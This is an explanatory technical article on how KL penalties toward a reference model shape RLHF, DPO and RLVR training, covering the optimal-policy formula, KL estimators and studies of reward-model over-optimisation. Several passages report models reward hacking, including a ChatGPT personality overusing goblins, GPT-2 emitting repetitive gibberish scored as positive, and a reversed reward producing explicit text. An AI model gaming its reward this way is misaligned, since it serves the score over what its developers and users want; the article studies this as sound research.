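# Staying Probable Under the Reference Model: Safeguard Against Reward Hacking or Bias Toward Dull Text

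## Reference models and two meanings of "staying probable"

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that developers train in several stages. In a late stage, the model receives rewards for answers that people or a program judge to be good, and often a penalty for drifting from an earlier version of itself, called the reference model. Developers add the penalty because rewards are imperfect, and a model trained on an imperfect reward without restraint can learn to give bad answers that score well. Researchers also use a text's probability under a fixed language model as a sign of the text's quality.

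Both practices favour text that stays probable under an older model, and the worry is that such text may be dull. How far that worry is justified depends on which of two meanings "staying probable" has, because the two can lead to opposite recommendations.

### How a text gets its probability

A language model predicts the next word in a text. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example in which the text so far is "So long and thanks for" and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next word, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Real models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and spread their probability over many thousands of them. To generate text, the program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and computes new probabilities for the next token. In the example, if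 the program draws "all", the probability that "the" comes next is 0.77.

The probability of a longer stretch of text is the product of the probabilities at each step. For "all the" that is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. For a long text the product is too small for a computer to store, so practitioners add logarithms instead. The log-probability of "all the" is -0.82 plus -0.26, or -1.08. Log-probabilities are never positive, and the closer they are to zero, the more probable the text. When the reference model does the scoring, this number is the text's *sample likelihood*.

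Long texts have lower log-probabilities than short ones because they have more steps. Perplexity corrects for this by averaging the log-probability per token, flipping the sign, and taking the exponential. More predictable text has lower perplexity. "All the" has a perplexity of about 1.7, as if the model had been choosing among 1.7 equally likely tokens at each step.

Jurafsky and Martin's 2025 draft of *Speech and Language Processing* presents perplexity as the standard measure of a language model, on the grounds that the better of two models gives higher probability to text it has not seen. Perplexity is thus defined as a way to grade models, and the definition does not guarantee that a model's probabilities are a good way to grade text.

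Entropy is a property of a whole distribution, not of a single text. It is the average negative log-probability that the distribution assigns to its own samples. It is high when probability is spread evenly over many outcomes and zero when one outcome is certain. As *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out, low entropy means that a model's continuations are predictable to that model, but not necessarily correct.

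### From base model to policy

Training starts with a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. It continues whatever text it gets, and that is not the same as answering a question. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned OpenAI's base model GPT-3 into an assistant, InstructGPT, in three steps:

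1. Hired contractors (there were about 40 in all) wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. This is supervised fine-tuning, and its product is the SFT model.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt from best to worst. The rankings trained a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. The gap between two answers' numbers stands for the odds that a person would prefer one to the other.
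3. The SFT model then wrote answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifted probability towards the answers that scored well.

The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. For a language model, the policy is a probability distribution over the possible answers to a prompt.

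In the third step the policy did not receive the reward model's score as it stood. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty, so that for an answer y to a prompt x the policy earned

reward(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives the answer and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the reference model gives it. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence between policy and reference model, and the whole subtracted term is the KL penalty. The coefficient β sets the price of departure.

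KL divergence is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and positive otherwise. It is often called a distance, but Lambert's *Regularization*, a chapter of an online book on RLHF, describes this usage as colloquial, because swapping the two distributions changes the value. RLHF puts the policy first. The penalty is therefore heavy where the policy often gives an answer that the reference model would hardly ever give, and much lighter where the policy seldom gives an answer that the reference model gives occasionally. There are too many possible answers to sum over, so training code samples some from the policy, computes the log-probability of each under both models, and averages the differences.

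In InstructGPT, the reference model was a frozen copy of the SFT model from which reinforcement learning started. Lambert calls an instruction-tuned model the most common choice and mentions an earlier reinforcement learning checkpoint as an alternative. Some developers skip supervised fine-tuning and apply reinforcement learning directly to the base model, so the base model is their reference if they measure departure from the starting point.

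Direct preference optimization (DPO), a relative of RLHF that Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, does not use a separate reward model, as *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains. It trains the policy on pairs of answers, one that a rater chose and one that the rater rejected. Training is meant to raise the chosen answer's probability, relative to the reference model, by more than the rejected one's. The reference model is therefore part of the training formula, where β again controls how closely the policy must stay to it.

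Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer, for instance against the known solution to a mathematics problem. Reference models have become less common in RLVR. Most RLHF implementations still had a KL penalty in 2026, but Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* of his course on the subject that many RLVR recipes for reasoning have none. The recipes for the Kimi models, from K2 to K3, have no reference model.

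According to Lambert, the change happened because a checking program is much harder to fool than a reward model. The penalty is meant to prevent such fooling, usually called reward hacking, in which a model scores high on the measured reward in ways that do not serve what the reward's designers wanted to measure.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mild case in a widely used product, ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained it to offer a "Nerdy" personality, using a reward for playful style, and its models began mentioning goblins and gremlins increasingly often. When staff compared answers to the same task with and without the creatures, the answers with them tended to score higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

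OpenAI does not use the term "reward hacking", but the case fits the definition, since the designers wanted playfulness and the reward paid for goblins. There was a sequel. OpenAI later found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the data for supervised fine-tuning of a newer model, GPT-5.5. (An SFT model that has learned from goblins would be a poor guard against goblins.)

### Four jokes

Suppose a user asks for a joke and only four answers are acceptable, all equally good. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

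One policy copies these odds exactly. Its KL divergence from the reference model is 0, and the average log-probability of its jokes under the reference model is about -1.28. Another policy outputs the first joke every time. Its average log-probability is higher, at log 0.4 or -0.92, but its KL divergence is 0.92. So the policy whose output is more probable under the reference model is further from that model.

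Two more policies fill in the picture:

| Policy | Average log-probability under the reference model | Entropy of the policy | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the odds | -1.28 | 1.28 | 0 |
| Always tells the first joke | -0.92 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Tells all four equally often | -1.51 | 1.39 | 0.12 |
| Always tells the fourth joke | -2.30 | 0 | 2.30 |

The policy that tells all four jokes equally often produces less probable output than the policy that always tells the first joke, but it is much closer to the reference model.

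The first column measures sample likelihood, averaged over what the policy produces. The last column measures *distributional closeness*, meaning how nearly the policy's whole spread of answers matches the reference model's. Entropy connects the two, since in every row the KL divergence equals the average log-probability with its sign flipped, minus the entropy. Lambert's *Course Prereqs* gives the general identity. A policy can lower its KL divergence by producing more probable text or by varying its output more. Always telling the first joke raises the average log-probability a little but reduces the entropy to zero.

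*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) makes this distinction by splitting the KL penalty into two terms. One rewards text that is probable under the reference model, the other rewards entropy, and the ordinary penalty weights them equally. Without the entropy term, only the likelihood of samples under the reference model is rewarded.

The difference shows most sharply when the reward has no opinion. All four jokes are equally good, so let them all earn the same reward. Under a KL penalty the best policy is then the one that copies the reference model's odds, whatever the size of β. Under a bonus for sample likelihood the best policy is to tell the first joke for ever, and this too holds for any size of bonus, however small. A weaker bonus would not bring the other three jokes back. (If the reward does favour one joke, the KL-penalised optimum tilts the reference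 model's odds towards that joke, by an amount that depends on β.)

The two demands agree about garbage, however. Suppose there is a fifth possible answer, a string of nonsense that the reward model happens to score highly but that has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference model. A policy that always produces this nonsense has an average log-probability of -13.8 and a KL divergence of 13.8. The two numbers match in magnitude because a policy with only one answer has no entropy. Either demand would heavily penalize this reward hacking, which is one reason people confuse them. An experiment that only checks whether the nonsense goes away cannot distinguish between them.

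Reading a single answer does not help either, because the first joke could have come from the copying policy or from the one that produces only that joke. Unlike sample likelihood, which is a property of one text, distributional closeness is a property of a policy, and it takes many samples to see. Out of a thousand requests, the copying policy produces the first joke about 400 times and the fourth about 100 times.

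Developers have wanted both things from the same penalty. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020), which trained models to summarise Reddit posts, gives two purposes for its KL term. The term is meant to act as an entropy bonus that keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and to keep summaries from straying too far from those the reward model saw in training. The first purpose concerns the spread of outputs, while the second could be served at least partly by a constraint on each individual summary.

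For any particular method, we need to know which of the two requirements it imposes and what that requirement preserves or suppresses. Requiring distributional closeness preserves the fourth joke, along with the reference model's faults in their original proportions. Requiring high sample likelihood keeps out the nonsense but also penalizes three good jokes only because the reference model produces them less often.

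## What the KL penalty does to a model

The KL penalty pulls the policy towards the reference model's whole distribution, while the reward pulls it towards high-scoring outputs. The balance depends on the penalty's weight, β. For an ideal policy that can represent any distribution, a short formula gives the exact result, and much of the argument for and against the penalty is based on that formula.

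### The best policy under the penalty

For a single prompt, training looks for the policy π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

The sums run over all possible answers y, and r(y) is the reward for an answer. The first sum is the expected reward and the second is the KL divergence from policy to reference model. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy as follows:

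1. The probabilities must add up to 1. To enforce this, add the term λ(Σ π(y) − 1), where λ is a number to settle later.
2. Differentiate with respect to each π(y) and set the result to zero: r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) − β + λ = 0.
3. Rearrange: log π(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β + a constant, the same for every answer.
4. Exponentiate, and choose the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

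The result is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all answers. Step 2 has a plain meaning. At the optimum every answer has the same reward after the penalty, so moving probability from one answer to another gains nothing.

In the four-joke example, if the fourth joke now earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, its weight at β = 1 grows from 0.1 to 0.1 × e, or about 0.27. The other weights stay at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. Dividing by the total, 1.17, gives the fourth joke a share of 23%.

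| | First joke | Second joke | Third joke | Fourth joke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 34% | 26% | 17% | 23% |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 24% | 18% | 12% | 45% |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 0.018% | 0.014% | 0.009% | 99.96% |

The first three jokes earn equal rewards, and their odds stay at 4:3:2 in every row, even the last, where one of the three appears only about once in 2,400 requests. So at every value of β, the optimal policy keeps the reference model's odds between answers with equal rewards. If the reference model tells one good joke a hundred times as often as another that earns the same reward, the optimal policy does too. This is one way mode collapse can arise, where a model's answers concentrate on a few of the many acceptable ones.

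An answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward, because the formula multiplies by that probability. Real language models give almost every string some tiny probability, so a large enough reward can make a rare answer common. For the one-in-a-million string of nonsense to become as common as the first joke, its reward must be 12.9 × β higher than the joke's. That is a large gap at β = 1, but it shrinks to 0.013 at β = 0.001, a value some researchers use.

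### The reference model as a prior

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior belief by the strength of new evidence and rescales the result. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that the penalty should be understood this way. The reference model is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence, and the optimal policy is the posterior.

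Their clearest case is a reward equal to the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, the optimal policy is exactly the reference model's distribution conditional on the text being inoffensive. Similarly, under a hard rule that a chatbot must never curse, the posterior removes every answer that contains a curse and leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged.

Korbak and colleagues point out that without the KL penalty, a policy that maximises expected reward puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, or on several if they tie. They stress that this problem is separate from reward hacking, because it would occur even with a reward that captured human preferences perfectly. People want to hear more than one joke, for example, even if one is the best.

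Korbak and colleagues also show that the penalised objective equals −β · KL(π‖π*) plus a constant. Maximising it therefore means bringing the policy π as close as possible to the posterior π*, which is variational inference. They conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models, and cite two pieces of evidence. Reward maximisation degenerates without a KL term, and comparable results come from Generative Distributional Control, a method that minimises a divergence from a target distribution but isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning.

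The Bayesian reading explains the form of the optimum well but is less helpful for choosing β. In the joke example, the prior odds on the fourth joke are 1 to 9. Its extra reward counts as evidence of 2.7 to 1 at β = 1 and 22,000 to 1 at β = 0.1, as though there were ten independent findings of the original strength. Nothing in Bayes' rule justifies counting one reward ten times, and Korbak and colleagues concede that their view offers limited guidance on such settings. The word "prior" also fits imperfectly, because a base model reflects what people tend to write rather than what one believes about good answers before seeing the evidence.

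### A likelihood bonus and an entropy bonus

As the earlier joke table showed, the KL penalty rewards both sample likelihood and entropy:

−KL(π‖π_ref) = (average of log π_ref(y) over the policy's answers) + (entropy of π)

Some later methods give the two bonuses separate weights. If a developer kept only the likelihood bonus, each answer would have a fixed score, r(y) + β log π_ref(y), and the policy's total would be an average of these scores. An average can't exceed the highest score, so the best policy always gives the top-scoring answer. With equal rewards, that is the first joke, as before. If the fourth joke earns 1 and the others 0, the best policy always tells the first joke when β is above 0.72 and always tells the fourth when β is below it. A mixture can be optimal only at the threshold, where the two jokes tie.

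The entropy bonus prevents this because it makes an answer worth less the more often the policy gives it. With only an entropy bonus, however, the optimum is proportional to exp(r(y)/β), which doesn't depend on the reference model. A string of nonsense with zero reward is then exactly as likely as a good joke with zero reward, and because there are vastly more strings of nonsense than jokes, the policy would produce zero-reward nonsense far more often than zero-reward jokes.

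*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) brought the KL penalty to neural sequence generators. The researchers had trained a small network on melodies from 30,000 songs, but it kept repeating notes. They wanted to reward it for following music theory rules while keeping what it had learned from real songs.

Their simplest method added each note's log-probability under a frozen copy of the original network to the reward. They showed that this likelihood bonus alone produces a deterministic policy, so after training they drew notes at random according to the learned scores. Their other two methods took their objective from KL control, a branch of control theory in which a controller maximises reward while staying near a prior policy. That objective adds one term, −log π, which is the entropy bonus.

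In the original network's melodies, 63% of notes belonged to excessively repeated runs. All three methods nearly eliminated these runs, and listeners preferred the resulting melodies to the original network's. Listeners had no clear preference between the likelihood-only method and the better of the two KL-control methods, perhaps because random sampling had restored the variety that the likelihood-only objective lacked. The other KL-control method produced the melodies that were most probable under the original network, but listeners liked them less. Jaques and colleagues heard sequences of repeated notes in these melodies and thought they probably came from the original network's tendency to repeat notes.

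*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the penalty to GPT-2, a much larger language model, with a reward model trained on human comparisons. The KL term was meant to act as an entropy bonus, to keep the model where the reward model was valid, and, in tasks where raters judged only style, to keep the text coherent and on topic.

Without the KL penalty, a model trained on an automatic reward for positive sentiment continued three different story openings with the same string, "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" With an entropy bonus but still no penalty for drifting from the reference model, it produced more varied gibberish. The sentiment classifier rated the output of both versions about 99.97% positive.

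In an experiment by Ziegler and colleagues, a bug reversed the reward but left the KL penalty's pull towards natural language intact, so the optimum became the reference model's distribution reweighted by exp(−r(y)/β). Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write only sexually explicit text, and to write it fluently, while the team slept. The penalty kept the text coherent but did not affect which coherent text the reward favoured.

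### How near training comes to the optimum

The formula describes the optimal policy, but a real network may fall short of it or learn a different one. Ziegler and colleagues checked this in the sentiment task, where they knew the reward exactly and could estimate the optimal policy's score by reweighting samples from the reference model. After two million training samples, their policy scored well below the optimum for its KL divergence. Longer training closed most of the gap.

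They also found that runs with the same β could end at quite different divergences. In some experiments they therefore set a target divergence and adjusted β by at most 2% per step, raising it when the divergence was above the target and lowering it when the divergence was below. For the sentiment task with human raters, the target was 10. At that divergence, a typical continuation is about 22,000 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model, which gives the policy considerable freedom in a text of about two dozen tokens.

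*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a less benign way to miss the optimum. Suppose a checking program accepts the first three jokes and rejects the fourth. As β shrinks, the ideal optimum approaches the reference model without the fourth joke, with the other three still in the ratio 4 : 3 : 2. Suppose also that the network cannot reproduce this exactly and has two options. It can tell the three good jokes in the right proportions but tell the fourth 1% of the time, or it can tell only the first joke. The varied policy has a KL divergence of 0.07 and the monotonous one 0.92. But the monotonous policy earns 0.01 more reward, which outweighs its larger KL penalty when β is below about 0.012.

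A network can easily learn to give a single correct answer, since it only has to put high probability on one token at each step. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* therefore predicts that a small β can drive training towards fewer and fewer distinct correct answers, even though the penalty is meant to preserve the reference model's range. The prediction is qualitative and depends on how badly the network fits the ideal distribution.

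### Estimating the penalty from samples

Training code uses sampled answers to estimate the divergence token by token, because an answer's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. Suppose the policy gives "all" a probability of 0.60 and then "the" a probability of 0.90, while the reference model gives them 0.44 and 0.77. The tokens' log-ratios are 0.31 and 0.16, so the phrase's log-ratio is 0.47.

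This plain log-ratio goes by the name K1. It is right on average but noisy, and it can be negative for a particular sample although the KL divergence never is. John Schulman, a reinforcement learning researcher, described two alternatives in a blog post. If u is the log-ratio, then K2 is u²/2 and K3 is u + exp(−u) − 1. For the policy that tells all four jokes equally often, the three estimates are:

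| Joke in the sample | K1 | K2 | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | -0.47 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Second | -0.18 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Third | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Fourth | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Average | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

The true divergence is 0.12, so K1 and K3 are correct on average and K2 is slightly off. K3 also varies less from sample to sample than K1, so it seems like the best choice.

Training requires the gradient of the divergence as well as its size, because the gradient shows how to change the network's parameters to reduce the divergence. Developers include the estimate in either the reward or the loss. InstructGPT's developers subtracted it from the reward, and the reinforcement learning algorithm then made heavily penalized answers rarer. GRPO, an algorithm popular for training reasoning models, includes it in the loss, which the software differentiates directly.

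The difficulty with the loss is that the KL divergence depends on the policy twice: through the log-ratio of each answer, and through how often each answer comes up. Differentiating an estimate on samples already drawn captures only the first. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, worked out the consequences:

- K1 in the loss has an expected gradient of zero. It adds noise and no restraint at all, whatever the value of β.
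- K2 in the loss has the correct gradient, despite its incorrect value.
- K3 in the loss has the gradient of a different divergence, with policy and reference model swapped.

Tang and Munos regard K3's restraining effect as an accident. The term exp(−u) − 1 averages to zero and is there only to reduce noise, so multiplying it by any number would leave the estimate right on average. But the whole gradient comes from that term, so doubling it doubles the penalty's force, and deleting it leaves K1, which exerts none. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proposes a patch that reports K3's value and uses K2's gradient.

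### Forward and reverse KL

The usual penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), is called reverse KL, and the swapped version, KL(π_ref‖π), is forward KL. (Tang and Munos use "reverse" for the swapped one, so the order is worth checking.) Reverse KL averages over the policy's answers, so it penalises the policy only where the policy puts probability, as Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The penalty for dropping an answer altogether is limited, and the policy that always tells the first joke has a reverse KL of 0.92. Forward KL averages over the reference model's answers, so it is infinite for the same policy, which never tells three jokes that the reference model does tell.

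For this reason textbooks describe reverse KL as "mode-seeking" and forward KL as "mode-covering". The labels can mislead here, because with the penalty alone both directions have the same optimum, an exact copy of the reference model. The optima differ when a reward is added. Under forward KL, Tang and Munos give the optimum as β · π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y)), where λ is chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1.

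With a reward of 1 for the fourth joke and β = 1, forward KL gives that joke a probability of 32%, compared with 23% under reverse KL. At β = 0.1, forward KL gives it the lower probability, 91%, which leaves 9% for the other three jokes. Reverse KL leaves them 0.04%. Under both penalties, answers with equal rewards keep the same odds relative to each other as in the reference model.

Forward KL can still concentrate a model on the best answer. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that the combined share of all other answers is at most β times their share under the reference model, divided by the gap in reward. In the joke example this bound is 0.9 × β, so a β of 0.01 leaves them less than 1%. Their share shrinks in proportion to β under forward KL and exponentially in 1/β under reverse KL.

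### What the choice of estimator changed in training

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested K1 and K3 in both places. They trained two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on math problems, used a program to check the answers, and varied β from 0.05 to 1.

| Estimator and place | Expected gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
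| K1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable in several runs |
| K3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3 in the loss | That of forward KL, token by token | Stable |

GRPO puts K3 in the loss. This trained smoothly, but putting K1 in the reward gave more accurate models. At β = 0.05, Qwen's relative gain in accuracy from using K1 in the reward instead was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology, which it had not trained on. Llama's gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on the sciences. In the stable settings, accuracy fell as β rose.

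Tang and Munos had found that the choice mattered much less. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics at β = 0.001, K3 in the loss and a correct gradient gave similar reward for a given divergence. They suggest this was because the policy stayed so close to the reference model that the two directions of KL were nearly equal. They saw a clear difference only when they trained the small model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one and the two started far apart.

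A larger β should keep the policy even closer to the reference model, so the direction of KL probably does not explain the gap that Shah and colleagues measured. The handling of later tokens may also explain it. An early token can lead to a point in the answer where the policy and reference model disagree strongly. K1 in the reward penalizes the early token for that later disagreement, while K3 in the loss treats each token separately. In the imitation experiment, Tang and Munos found that counting the later tokens reduced the divergence faster.

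Readers comparing published results therefore can't tell from β alone how strongly a penalty held the policy back. For example, a run with K1 in the loss has, on average, no KL penalty even when β is 1.

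## How well the penalty limits reward hacking

Testing whether the KL penalty protects against reward hacking requires a measure of true quality that is separate from the reward used in training. Human judgement is the obvious choice, but collecting it at every step of dozens of training runs is too expensive, so most of the evidence comes from experiments in which a second model replaces human judges.

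### A gold reward and its proxies

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set the pattern for these experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth, or *gold reward*. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the labels. They then optimised a policy against one proxy at a time and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

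The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Researchers call this pattern over-optimisation.

Gao and colleagues optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which involves no training of the policy: the reference model writes n answers, and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This selection amounts to a new policy, and its KL divergence from the reference model has a simple formula:

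KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To see why, let u be the fraction of the reference model's answers that score below a given answer. For a single random answer, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n answers, its density is n · u^(n−1), which is concentrated near 1. The log-ratio of the two densities is log n + (n − 1) · log u, and the average of log u over best-of-n answers is −1/n. Substituting that average gives the formula.

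Best-of-4 therefore has a KL of 0.64, best-of-16 has 1.8, best-of-1,000 has 5.9 and best-of-60,000 has 10. If no two answers tie, these values are the same for every prompt and every proxy.

For each method, Gao and colleagues fitted a curve that gives the gain in gold reward as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence. The constants a and b depend on the proxy:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
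|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold reward | d · (a − b · d) | d · (a − b · log d) |
| Value of d at the peak | a / 2b | exp(a/b − 1) |
| KL at which the whole gain is gone | 4 times the KL at the peak | 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve is less reliable because its slope is infinite at d = 0, where the researchers think it probably fails.

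Larger proxies had a smaller b, so gold reward peaked later and higher. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance, whatever their size. Policy size mattered surprisingly little. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, which is good evidence that, for a given proxy and method, distance from the reference model predicts when hacking begins.

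Gao and colleagues distinguish two reasons why the gold score lags behind the proxy score. The first is noise in the proxy, since choosing answers with high proxy scores favors those that the noise happens to raise. Under simple assumptions, this slows the gain in gold score but never reverses it. A reversal requires another cause, such as answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding extra length well after it stops helping.

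### The penalty as early stopping

Almost all of these reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. In one experiment, Gao and colleagues added penalties of various strengths and found that the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. A run with a penalty followed the same curve as a run without one but settled at an earlier point on it, much as if someone had stopped the run early.

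The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL. This fits the formula for the optimal policy, which earns the highest possible proxy reward for its distance from the reference model. The formula does not guarantee a higher gold reward, and in this experiment gold reward did not measurably increase.

Lambert states in *Over Optimization*, another chapter of the online book on RLHF, that a higher KL penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL distance, though training may take longer to reach that distance. Gao and colleagues did not find this, but caution that their result could be particularly sensitive to training settings. Their algorithm, PPO, also limits how far each update moves the policy from its own recent version. This indirect limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, and they do not know why.

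Early stopping is still useful. But to choose a β that makes training settle near the peak in quality, a developer needs a measure of quality other than the proxy to locate that peak. A developer with such a measure could also monitor it and stop the run by hand. The penalty has the advantage that it keeps limiting the run when nobody is monitoring it.

### Equal distances, unequal risks

Each curve applies to only one method, and Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to raise the gold reward and to lower it again. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

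KL is a poor measure for comparing policies because it counts every change in a policy's probabilities, including those that affect neither the proxy reward nor the true reward. A policy that starts every answer with "Certainly" may be far from the reference model without being better or worse. A small, targeted change can also alter behaviour substantially while KL stays low.

In the joke example, the reference model writes a particular string of nonsense one time in a million. Best-of-16 can only return one of 16 answers sampled from the reference model, so it returns the nonsense at most 16 times in a million. Its KL is 1.8, and a trained policy with the same KL could return the nonsense in about one answer out of six.

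### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO and similar methods have no separate reward model to exploit, but they still over-optimise. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of β each, and GPT-4 judged how often the models' summaries beat those in the dataset.

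The win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence from the reference model grew. Runs with a weak penalty on this divergence often peaked after only a quarter of the training data and then got worse. IPO, whose loss targets a fixed margin between the chosen and rejected answers, degraded less, and the largest IPO model showed little or no over-optimisation.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well. So the data confirm the hump but do not show which curve describes it.

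Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to training pairs that don't fully determine the policy. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the data contain only two comparisons: one rater preferred the first answer to the second, and another preferred the second to the first. If the reference model gives these two answers equal probability, DPO's loss is at its minimum whenever the policy does too. The policy could give each a probability of one half, or it could give both a probability of zero and always produce the third answer, which no rater has seen.

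DPO's loss compares the policy with the reference model only on answers in the dataset, while RLHF's penalty applies to whatever the policy produces. In a small artificial task, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three methods shifted substantial probability to sequences outside the training data.

Under smaller KL budgets, answer length explained more of the difference between the policy and the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a tightly constrained model relies on the simplest feature that raters seem to like.

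### How much distance the data can support

A proxy trained on more comparisons should tolerate more optimisation, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, they argue, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

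They assume a large pool of possible answers whose gold rewards are drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Under this assumption, the gain has two upper bounds.

The KL budget K puts one limit on how much a policy can gain. If the reference model chooses among answers without any knowledge of their rewards, a general inequality holds the gain of any policy whose KL divergence from the reference model is at most K to K/t + tσ²/2, for every positive t. This bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K), which explains the square root of KL in the earlier curves.

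The data also limit how much the policy can gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and only some fraction p of these suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The policy can therefore at best find the best of about 2pM answers, and the best of N draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ lies at most about σ√(2 log N) above the mean.

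Aouad and colleagues also show how to come close to the lower of the two ceilings. They take about √(2M) answers and compare every pair. For each prompt, they draw about e^K of the answers that suit it and choose the highest-ranked one. This is best-of-n with n = e^K, so its KL is at most log n, or K.

The KL budget K should therefore grow logarithmically with the number of comparisons M. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one risks optimising errors in the proxy. Collecting ten times as many comparisons adds only 2.3 to log M, so it justifies only a modest increase in K. The theory gives this rate of growth, but developers still have to find the budget itself by experiment.

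To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with n up to 8,192. They also tried reweighting sampled answers by exp(r(y)/β), which approximates the ideal policy under a KL penalty.

Peak gold reward rose roughly in a straight line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. This is slow growth, since √log M increases by 40% between 600 comparisons and 300,000. The straight line explained 97 to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward when the labels were free of noise, and about 95 to 96% when random noise had changed a third of them. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted far worse, but log M fitted almost as well as √log M. For the smallest proxy, log M explained 99.0%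 of the variation with noise-free labels, compared with 99.2% for √log M, and it fitted slightly better than √log M with noisy labels. Each fit used only ten trained proxies, so the evidence for slow growth is much stronger than the evidence for the exact square root.

These fits describe the height of the peak, not the KL at which it occurs, so the advice on budgets rests mainly on the theory. The experiment also did not include policies trained by reinforcement learning, which Aouad and colleagues leave to future work.

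### When rare errors are enormous

The two ceilings explain why the gains stop, but not why quality can then fall, which depends on the proxy's errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) split the reward into true utility plus an error and ask how often the error is extremely large.

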